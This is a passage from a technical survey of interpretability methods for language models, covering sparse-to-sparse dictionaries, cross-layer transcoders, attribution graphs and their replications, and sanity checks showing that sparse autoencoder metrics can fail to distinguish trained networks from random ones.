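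loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖².

Suppose the real list has feature 7 at 3 and feature 20 at 1, while the predicted list has feature 7 at 2 and feature 31 at 1. The loss is (3 − 2)² + 1² + 1² = 3.

Phase 2 runs backwards so that every layer has a finished target already connected to the output. In a steering test on GPT-2 Large, described below, the full method shifted the sentiment of generated text by 0.197, compared with 0.174 when phase 2 ran forwards and 0.160 when it ran in a random order. The shift was 0.157 without phase 1 and 0.171 when K stayed at 64 in both phases.

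#### The correspondence matrix

To link features in neighbouring layers, Kaneko and colleagues multiply one layer's decoder by the next layer's encoder:

M = Eₜ₊₁ Dₜ.

The entry in row j and column i is the dot product of feature i's decoder direction with feature j's encoder direction, as in the transcoder formula. The matrix omits offsets and the TopK step, so a large entry shows only that feature i could influence feature j. Because the decoder predicts the whole residual stream, a large entry can mean either that the layer computed something from feature i or that the residual stream carried feature i forward.

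The Top-5 score measures how concentrated the links are. For each feature, it adds up the absolute values of the five largest entries in its column, ranked by absolute value, and divides by the sum for the whole column. If a column has entries of 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and ten of 0.1, its score is 9/10 = 0.9. The effective number of targets summarises the whole column and equals n if the weight is spread evenly over n features.

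The table shows the results for GPT-2 Small, where each layer has 12,288 features. The last three columns are explained below.

| Method | Top-5 score | Effective targets | Output KL | Effect of ablation | Sentiment shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.206 | 51.2 | 0.094 | 0.076 | 0.124 |
| Transcoder | 0.268 | 35.4 | 0.081 | 0.109 | 0.131 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.298 | 31.2 | 0.058 | 0.164 | 0.155 |
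| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.315 | 28.4 | 0.073 | 0.139 | 0.146 |
| Crosscoder | 0.345 | 25.6 | 0.066 | 0.152 | 0.149 |
| S2S | 0.495 | 16.2 | 0.056 | 0.192 | 0.167 |

S2S had the most concentrated links on all eight models tested, which came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. A version that forced all layers to share one encoder did worse than ordinary SAEs, so giving features the same index at every layer is not enough to align them.

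Even for the SAE, these Top-5 scores are higher than expected from simple geometry. If all encoder directions were equally long, 12,283 unrelated features would have chance cosines of about 0.03 each, ignoring signs, which add up to about 350. Five perfect matches would then hold only 1.4% of the total. For five features to hold 49.5%, nearly all the other encoder directions must be very short or much closer to perpendicular than random ones.

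#### What the scores share with the training objective

S2S trains each layer to predict the next layer's features, so it should do well on any measure of how closely the two layers' features correspond. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge this and use the correspondence scores only to check that training had its intended effect.

One of their controls shows that training can easily raise the Top-5 score. They replaced the decoder and encoder between layers with a single unrestricted matrix that maps one sparse list to the next. Averaged over the eight models, its Top-5 score was 0.766, compared with 0.537 for S2S. But in this control, a linear map from one layer's encoder values to the next layer's explained only 31% of the variance in the next layer's values, compared with 59% for S2S. Assuming that the vector doesn't change gave 32%.

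Another control started from the same phase-1 dictionaries on GPT-2 Large and received the same extra training, but continued to predict full vectors. Its Top-5 score was 0.314, compared with 0.545 for S2S, so the gain comes from the sparse target, not longer training. The sparse target made predictions only slightly less accurate, raising the unexplained share of the next vector's variance from 13.7% to 14.2%.

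Three other tests don't use the correspondence scores:

- **Output preservation.** The experimenters replaced the vector after one layer with the method's version and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities. The average KL over all models was 0.048 for S2S and 0.052 for end-to-end SAEs, which did slightly better on Pythia-410M. This test is not fully independent, since S2S trains its last layer on the same quantity and the team chose its settings by it.
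- **Ablation.** They removed the one, two, four or eight most active features at a layer and measured how much further the output moved from the original. The average was 0.216 for S2S and 0.185 for end-to-end SAEs, with Pythia-160M as the exception. On GPT-2 Large, removing the top features had 1.52 times the effect of removing others with matched activation, compared with 1.37 times for end-to-end SAEs.
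- **Steering.** They adjusted features at all layers to make text more positive or negative, or to make answers more truthful. They scaled every method's changes to shift the output probabilities by the same amount. S2S had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and the lead over every other method was significant in 12.

Ablation and steering provide the most independent evidence. They show that S2S features affect the output, but unlike the removal tests on flow graphs, they don't test the links between features.

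#### Following features through GPT-2 Large

Taking the largest entry in each column and repeating the step at the next layer gives a chain of features. One layer-14 feature fires on phrases such as "excellent performance" and "highly recommended". Its strongest successors at the next three layers held 31%, 29% and 27% of the total link weight. In other chains, a feature for speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it, and two features for attribution merged. A feature for local grammar gradually lost any clear successor, as the largest share of link weight fell from 17% to 7%.

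Across 20 chains, the strongest successor held an average of 28% of the weight at the first step and 24% at the fourth. For end-to-end SAEs, the figures were 17% and 15%. These shares again overlap with the training objective, so comparing the features' meanings is more informative. One language model described 50 layer-17 features and their strongest successors, and another judged that the two features represented the same concept in 72% of S2S pairs, 48% of end-to-end SAE pairs and 2% of random pairs. However, a successor that the layer computed from the earlier feature could have a different meaning, so this check measures persistence of meaning more than computation.

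### Reading a feature's role from weights alone

If fixed weights determine the links between features, it may be possible to learn what a feature does without running any text through the model. Liu and Deng tried this with existing SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They compared features with input and output tokens, as described earlier, and also examined how each feature affects the next layer's attention.

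An attention head computes a query and a key for every token, and a token attends most to earlier tokens whose keys match its query. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the head's query and key matrices, after normalisation, gives the feature's own query qᵢ and key kᵢ. The attention score from feature i to feature j is then

score = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √n,

where n is the length of the head's query vectors. Liu and Deng calculated this for every pair of features and converted the scores into attention weights, as if each feature were a separate token. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, it gave over 95% of its attention to ten other features. A key hub is a feature that receives an average of over 25% of the attention of the ten features that attend to it most.

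They checked these predictions by removing features from real prompts. Removing a query specialist changed the attention at that token far more than removing another feature with an equally long decoder direction. The median ratio of the two changes was between 43 and 2,161, depending on the layer and model. For key hubs, it was between 9 and 37.

The number of specialists in Gemma 2 rises and falls every two layers, which matches the model's alternation between attending to nearby tokens and attending to the whole text. Llama, which doesn't alternate this way, doesn't show the pattern. In most layers, features tied to particular output tokens participate less in attention than other features do. Early in Llama, features that recognise input tokens can participate more.

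The calculation treats each feature as if it were the only one active at its token, but a real token has dozens of active features that jointly determine its query and key. It also includes pairs of features that may never occur in the same text. Weights can therefore show which interactions are possible, but finding out which ones happen requires activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* covers a tool for each approach. WeightLens infers a feature's meaning from weights, while CircuitLens examines which inputs activated the feature and how it then affected the output.

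## Tracing one prompt from input to output

An attribution graph combines a dictionary's fixed weights with the activations on one prompt to show how each active feature contributed to later features and to the predicted token. Dunefsky et al. and Ge et al. drew early versions for GPT-2 small. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey et al. at Anthropic developed the method further and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. They replaced every MLP with sparse features, corrected the replacement so that it reproduced the model's output on one prompt, calculated what each feature contributed, discarded the minor contributors, and tested the result by changing features in the original model.

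### Training a cross-layer transcoder

When each layer has its own transcoder, a concept that several layers strengthen appears as a chain of near-duplicate features. Such chains are common because, in many models, the residual stream vector grows longer with depth and each block rescales it before reading it, so early content fades unless later layers amplify it.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent the whole chain as one feature. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the vector that the MLP in layer ℓ reads and y_ℓ is the MLP's output, then

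a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ.

The second line adds up contributions from the features of every layer up to ℓ, each through its own decoder matrix. The training loss is

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ),

where dᵢ joins all of feature i's decoder directions into one long vector, and λ and c are settings. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature has a penalty of about λ however strong it is.

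Joining the directions, which Anthropic's crosscoder team had avoided, makes the penalty lower for one feature that writes to many layers than for several features that each write to one layer.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 processor, and training one with 5 million features for the 9B model would take about 3,844 hours.

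### Replacing the MLPs

Replacing every MLP output with the CLT's prediction gives a replacement model, in which the attention blocks still work normally. In the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. Errors accumulate because each layer reads vectors that the earlier replacements have altered.

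A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model with three corrections:

- They fix every attention weight at its value in the original model's run.
- They fix the numbers by which layer normalisation divides each vector.
- They add an error term, ε_ℓ = y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ, at every layer and token.

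If an MLP's output is (5, 2) and the features predict (4, 2), the error term is (1, 0). Adding all the error terms makes every activation and the final output match the original exactly. This match is automatic, so it isn't evidence that the features are good. Even a CLT with no active features would match exactly, because the error terms would supply each MLP's entire output.

### Calculating the contributions

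Once attention and normalisation are fixed, the features' own thresholds are the only nonlinear steps left. A feature's value before its threshold is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ · (J_ℓ e_t).

Here, d_s,ℓ is the direction that s writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder direction of t. The matrix J_ℓ carries e_t back through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads to the token and layer where s writes. The sum runs over the layers from s up to the last one before t.

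Suppose that s has an activation of 2 at layer 3 and writes (1, 0) at layer 3, (0.5, 0.5) at layer 4 and (0, 3) at layer 5. Feature t reads the same token before the MLP in layer 5, with the encoder direction (2, 1). If we ignore attention and normalisation, J_ℓ leaves the writes unchanged. The first two writes add up to (1.5, 0.5), whose dot product with (2, 1) is 3.5. Multiplying by the activation of s gives a contribution of 2 × 3.5 = 7. The write at layer 5 is added after t reads, so it doesn't affect t.

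The graph has a node for each active feature at each token, each token embedding, each error term and each likely output token. One backward pass through the model gives all the contributions to a node. Error terms contribute to later nodes but have no inputs of their own, so tracing stops at them.

### Pruning and labelling

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the contributions to each node and divide them by their total, so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the total influence along paths of every length is

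B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Suppose an output token receives 6 from feature F and 2 from an error term, and F receives 3 from a token embedding and −1 from another error term. Using absolute values, F accounts for 6/8, or 75%, of the influence on the output. The embedding accounts for 3/4 of the influence on F, so its share of the influence on the output is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. The other 44% comes from the two error terms.

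Two scores summarise how much of a graph the features explain. The replacement score, here 0.56, is the share of influence that starts in token embeddings rather than in error terms. The completeness score, here 0.75, is the share of the important nodes' direct input that comes from something other than error terms, so it gives partial credit for nodes that the features only partly explain.

In the 18-layer model's graph for the word "telephone" after "Examiner interviews are available via", the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80. So about 39% of the influence started in error terms. With separate transcoders for each layer, the replacement score was 0.37, although completeness was nearly as high at 0.78.

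By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the links that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the links. In a graph for completing an acronym, raising the node cutoff to 95% increased the number of nodes from 55 to 236 and completeness from 0.70 to 0.87.

A person then labels the remaining features based on the text that activates them, the tokens they promote, and their links to other features. The researchers also group features that play similar roles into "supernodes". They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed, so they rely on their own judgment.

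### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku. One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contains both routes. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both promote "Austin", directly and through a "say Austin" group. In the other route, the Dallas features promote "Austin" directly.

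To test the two-step route, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed groups of features in the original model by setting each feature's activation to a negative multiple of its original value. They had labeled and grouped the features beforehand.

- Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. The model then named other state capitals.
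- Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas group largely unchanged.
- Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

They also replaced Texas with California on the Dallas prompt by suppressing the Texas features and activating the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, but those outside the United States sometimes needed a stronger change.

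The Sacramento result is the best evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate step, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas and any memorised direct link from Dallas to Austin was still available. It does not show how much that link normally contributes.

Some of the other effects are less informative than they look. When Ameisen and colleagues change a CLT feature, they change its contribution over a range of layers and hold the MLP outputs in that range at values calculated in advance. Otherwise, the change to a feature that writes at layers 2 and 3 could take effect twice, since layer 3 may already respond to the change at layer 2. With attention also fixed, this method almost guarantees that the direct effects in the graph will appear. If Dallas feeds Texas directly, suppressing Dallas will weaken Texas. A more informative test is whether the change then spreads to "say Austin" and to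 the answer.

Setting features to zero often changed the output too little, probably because the labelled features carry only part of the mechanism. The interventions therefore needed negative multiples.

### How well the graphs predict changes

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs on 20 prompts for the 18-layer model. They removed every feature in each graph and measured the effect on later features. The Spearman correlation between the predicted influence and the actual effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly.

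A stricter test makes the same change in the original model and the local replacement model and compares their responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, more in the size of the responses than in their direction. The researchers suspect that fixing the normalisation is partly responsible. Larger CLTs did no better and sometimes did slightly worse.

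The successful tests on individual prompts were easier to pass because they usually changed a whole group of features, checked only whether other groups became more or less active, and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from the successes. In one case where the graphs failed, a user disguised a request for malicious code with scrambled capitals and spelling. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal.

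A CLT can also get the path from input to output wrong. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features at layer 1. The average path was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other, which the CLT graph left out.

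*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates the problem in a small logical model whose circuit is known. The CLT replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same answers, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The direct link from Dallas to Austin might therefore be a real shortcut in Haiku, or partly a product of the CLT. The two-step route is harder to dismiss as a product of the CLT, because the penalty discourages it.

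### Why one graph is not a general circuit

The Dallas graph depends on the activations, attention weights and error terms from one prompt. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen compare such graphs to "execution traces", records of one run of a program, in a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

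Prompts with the same answer may activate different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

A graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity affects the output. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default on questions, but features for familiar names suppress them. When Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are missing from the graph, even though Haiku might have declined to answer if they had stayed active. The researchers found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

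It would help to have links that hold for every prompt. If we leave out attention, the CLT provides them. The virtual weight from s to t is

V(s→t) = (sum of the directions s writes before t reads) · e_t.

Many of these weights have no effect in practice, because they connect features that never fire together. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, this was true of a significant share of even the very largest positive weights. One remedy is to scale each weight by how the two features fire:

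adjusted weight = V(s→t) × mean(a_s a_t) / mean(a_t).

This removed many unrelated connections for a feature that promotes the names of games. But it also ranks some tiny weights highly because the features they connect often fire together, and it misses suppression because a feature rarely fires alongside one that reliably switches it off.

Restricting the analysis to a narrow task worked better. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most of the links then made sense. Features for the two numbers feed "lookup" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. These in turn feed features for sums ending in 5. A parallel route estimates the size of the sum. On 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98 but left the size estimate mostly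 intact.

Even so, the CLT may represent addition differently from how the model performs it. Other researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen point out that CLT graphs show separate lookup features instead of this structure, because training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not for preserving its geometry.

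### What fixed attention leaves out

Like the earlier transcoder circuits, a graph with fixed attention weights cannot show why a token attended where it did. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word rather than another.

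Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap in July 2025. Before attention scores become weights, a head's score for two tokens is

score = x_qᵀ W x_k,

where x_q is the vector of the token that is looking back (the query side), x_k is the vector of the earlier token (the key side), and W combines the head's query and key matrices. An SAE breaks each vector into a sum of features, an offset and an error. Multiplying out gives

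score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ) + terms with offsets and errors,

so each pair of features, one from each token, has its own contribution. Ge and colleagues had used the same idea on GPT-2 small. Here is an invented example with two features on each side:

| Query feature (activation) | Key feature (activation) | dᵢᵀ W dⱼ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a name (2) | Is a name (3) | 1 | 6 |
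| Expects a name (2) | Ends a sentence (1) | 0 | 0 |
| Follows a comma (1) | Is a name (3) | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Follows a comma (1) | Ends a sentence (1) | 2 | 2 |

The score is 6.5, mostly because one token expects a name and the other is one.

Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to a link. For a source feature s and a target feature t, head h contributes

a_s a_t (d_tᵀ O_h V_h d_s) × attention_h,

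where V_h and O_h are the matrices with which the head transforms what it moves, and attention_h is its attention weight between the two tokens. With transcoders, information can pass through many heads between two features, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. The team therefore used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each link passes through at most one head at a time. The drawback is that links through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt at hand.

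#### Aunts, exam answers and bananas

In the "Aunt Sally" case, the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching a first-name feature on "Sally" with a title feature on the preceding "Aunt". When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of the later heads, Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and instead predicted typical names for aunts.

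Getting this effect required changing 3% to 10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensated for the change. When the attention of the other heads was held fixed, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

Haiku also answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The heads attended to the option that carried "correct answer" features. Suppressing these features on the right option and adding them to a wrong one shifted the model's answer. The graph explains less about how Haiku identified 1945 as correct, because error terms hid most of that computation.

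When Haiku checks "The color of a banana is yellow", some heads respond when the two concepts fit together, and others respond when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The team had expected Haiku to recall the color of bananas and compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of this.

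The method explains attention scores better than it explains the final attention weights. Tokens compete for attention, so a high score has little effect if another token's score is much higher. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the contributions at every token, including negative ones, but someone still has to work out by hand which ones mattered.

### Replications and open tools

In May 2025, Anthropic released an open library that Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed in its fellowship programme. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library as a single tool for finding, displaying and checking feature circuits. The library first supported per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and later added CLTs and other models. People can make graphs on the website Neuronpedia without running any software themselves, and had made over 7,000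 by the time of the joint review.

According to the joint review, these replications reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense, but parts of them were uninterpretable, and error terms often blocked the important paths. CLTs gave better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even when both had the same number of weights, but the difference was not dramatic.

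A replacement model can get better at matching the original model's output while getting worse at explaining it. In one experiment on GPT-2, researchers trained a set of per-layer transcoders further to bring the full replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

#### A known mechanism in GPT-2

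Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method to the year-completion task that Dunefsky and colleagues had used for transcoders. The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Other researchers had earlier found neurons in GPT-2 small that promote years after the start year and suppress years before it.

Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 589,824 features, of which 79 were active on average. The replacement model had a token accuracy of 59%. Goodfire considers this consistent with Anthropic's results, though Anthropic excluded easy tokens when it measured its accuracy of 50%.

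The CLT found many features that promote larger numbers, but together they do not form the simple mechanism described in the earlier study. The feature that contributed most to the prediction "18" promotes high years almost regardless of the start year, so it would promote 62 even when the start year is 1790. Another contributes only when the start year is 11. One of the more influential features promotes small numbers, although the task calls for larger ones.

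One surprising feature promotes even numbers after odd ones and, in ordinary text, fires before the second half of contrasts such as "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests that choosing features from many prompts, as the earlier study did, might give a cleaner circuit.

#### Larger models and other kinds of data

Training CLTs still takes a lot of compute and storage. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents a library intended to make it more practical. They trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features at each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. Compression reduced the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4. On GPT-2 and Llama, they report explained variance of 0.7 to 0.8, replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. They also tried training directly for the replacement score, but the results were unstable. Their graphs still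 use fixed attention.

Other groups have built these graphs for more models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) covers Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Building a graph for these models takes a minute or two if it includes only the 7,500 most influential features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders to trace models that take both images and text, and relies on human experts to extract the final circuit.

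Mazur and colleagues compared their graphs of image generators with the effects of removing features one at a time. The median Spearman correlation was 0.69 for image features in FLUX.1 schnell, 0.64 in FLUX.1 dev and 0.57 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs from the research group OpenMOSS that include features for attention and trace the reasons for attention scores.

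#### Planning a rhyme

The result on planning has been the hardest to reproduce so far. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to continue a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" affected the last word only when the researchers made the change at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

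In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried this on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six public CLTs. In all seven combinations, steering worked at only one position, as it had in Haiku. But that position was the last token before the rhyming word, or in one case the token before that, and never the line break. The effect was large enough to change the text in only two combinations.

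Jacopin then steered at the line break while the models wrote a whole line. In 703 of 720 samples, the added word became the first word of the line, and the rhyme did not change. These CLTs were much smaller than Anthropic's, and Jacopin chose features by the words they promote, which could miss features that represent a plan. In a final test without the CLTs, Jacopin replaced the line break's entire vector at every layer with the one from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

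Missing features cannot explain that last result, so these small models probably do not store a planned rhyme at the line break. They may still plan elsewhere, and larger models may behave differently. Jacopin notes that other researchers have reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argue that planning emerges as models grow.

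## Why feature activations alone do not determine the computation

Suppose that features A and B always fire together with equal strength, and that a feature C in the next layer fires whenever they do. C's activation is a weighted sum of theirs:

C = w_A × A + w_B × B.

When A and B both have an activation of s, C's activation is (w_A + w_B) × s, so the activations determine only the sum of the two weights. The table shows three networks in which this sum is 2, on a token where A and B both have an activation of 3.

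| Weights from A and B | C normally | C after removing A | C after removing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 and 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Without intervention, the three networks have the same activations on every token in the text. More text would help distinguish them only if it included a case in which A fires without B. Otherwise, researchers have to look at the weights or remove a feature.

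The example also assumes that A and B are units that the network itself computes with. Features from a trained dictionary may not be.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

In January 2025, some interpretability researchers argued that dictionaries trained on one layer at a time are likely to find features of the activations instead of features of the model. Features of the activations compactly describe the statistics of a layer's vectors, while features of the model are the units that its later steps use. One way to define features of the model is as the set of features that gives the simplest causal diagram of the whole network.

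#### Patterns that the network does not use

Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and in all its data the pairs lie on a complicated curve. If the later layers treat x and y as unrelated, the computation doesn't depend on the curve. An SAE would still place its features along the curve, because all the vectors lie on it. Any large body of text likewise has many more regularities than a model of limited size can use, and some of the unused ones will remain in the activations.

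Changing a feature and checking whether the output changes can reveal that a direction has no effect, but it is less reliable for confirming that the feature is the right one. If a dictionary direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction that later layers use, moving the vector one unit along the dictionary direction also moves it 0.8 units along the one those layers use. The output will then change even though the dictionary direction is not the right one.

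Using several layers does not necessarily help either. If an MLP only rotates the plane that contains the curve, a crosscoder could learn features for pieces of the curve before and after the rotation, and a transcoder could learn to predict one set from the other.

#### Different pieces of the same curve

An SAE with 500 features might cover a curve in a ten-dimensional space by giving each feature a short segment. The network might instead use 100 directions, spaced widely along most of the curve and closely where small differences affect its output. Some of the SAE's features would be similar to the network's directions, but most would not. An SAE trained on the vectors entering GPT-2 small's first layer does learn features that divide up a curve in this way. The curve represents a token's position in the text.

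#### Red squares

Suppose a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers use color and shape separately. A dictionary with features for red, blue, square and circle needs two active features for each object, while a dictionary with a feature for each combination needs one. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, training for sparsity favors the combination features.

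SAEs do not always learn combinations. If k colors and k shapes are present at once, separate features need 2k active entries and combined ones need k². With k = 3, that is 6 compared with 9, so training favors the separate features. But the later layers could still be using the combinations. The sparsest description depends on what occurs together in the data, and the network does not necessarily compute with that description.

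Some researchers doubt that this matters much, because one can add up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" to get the effect of "red", and because knowing that a model represents red squares at all is already useful. Researchers who think it does matter reply that the same argument would apply to individual neurons, whose activations also contain everything the later layers use, and that dictionaries were supposed to save researchers the work of finding the right combinations.

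#### By-products of a calculation

An MLP can approximate x² with three neurons that compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2). At x = 3, their activations are 3, 2 and 1. If the output weights are 1, 2 and 2, the result is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The same weights give 4 at x = 2 and 1 at x = 1.

Only this weighted sum affects the later layers. Activations of 5, 1 and 1 would have the same effect as 3, 2 and 1. An SAE trained on the neurons' activations doesn't use the output weights, so it may learn one feature for small values of x and another for large ones, neither of which would correspond to x². Both could still look interpretable, since both depend on x.

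In an MLP with three neurons, it is easy to separate the results from the by-products by reading the output weights. This would be much harder in a large MLP that computes tens of thousands of functions on overlapping groups of neurons. Transcoders should do better because they predict the MLP's output, though they might need several features to represent one function.

#### How far the argument goes

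The proponents accept that these examples are not conclusive, because they show what could go wrong but not how often it does in a language model. They conclude that a good decomposition very likely needs information about how the network uses its activations, which end-to-end and sparse-to-sparse training provide to some extent.

There is also a case for keeping activations in the analysis. A classifier's weights may show exactly how it separates inputs of type A from inputs of type B. But we cannot tell whether the classifier is safe without knowing what A and B are, because the same weights could be harmless on one kind of data and dangerous on another.

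### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has no learned computation, so if an SAE trained on one gets good scores, those scores cannot be evidence of learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

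They compared each trained model with three random versions. In the first, they redrew every weight matrix at random with its original mean and variance. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings and unembeddings. The third used the model's weights from before training. As a control, they ran the trained model but replaced a token's embedding with a new random vector every time the token appeared, so no token had a consistent meaning.

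For each SAE, a language model described 100 features from examples, then used the descriptions to judge which marked tokens activated them. On the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random scores differed more for small models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found that such scores distinguish trained from random networks.

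Heap and colleagues suggest that the text itself may supply the structure. Most words are rare, so a list z of which words are present is sparse. If the embeddings turn this list into x = Dz, a random matrix W turns x into

Wx = (WD)z.

Although the directions have changed, the sparse list is the same, and an SAE may be able to recover it. In toy experiments, passing word vectors through a random MLP even made them easier to describe sparsely. Heap and colleagues do not establish whether random transformers mostly preserve sparse structure or create it.

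A different measurement did separate the networks. For each feature, they worked out the share p_t of its total activation that came from each token t, and calculated the entropy:

entropy = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t (in bits).

Entropy is 0 for a feature that fires on one token and 2 for one that fires equally on four. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, while in random models it tended to stay lower. This fits the earlier evidence that features in trained networks depend less on single tokens after the first layers. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature represents an abstract concept, because entropy was highest in the control, where the tokens were meaningless.

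The study therefore shows that description scores are poor evidence of learned computation, but SAEs may still find more in a trained network than in a random one. The 96-seed experiment on GPT-2 suggests that they do, since far fewer features were stable across seeds when the network's weights were random.

#### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network unchanged and randomised part of the dictionary. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B in four ways. In the first, they trained the whole SAE. In the other three, they fixed the decoder directions at random values, fixed the encoder directions at random values, or kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

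The table compares reconstruction using JumpReLU with causal editing using BatchTopK. The editing test replaces some of one token's features with another token's, for example to make a model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
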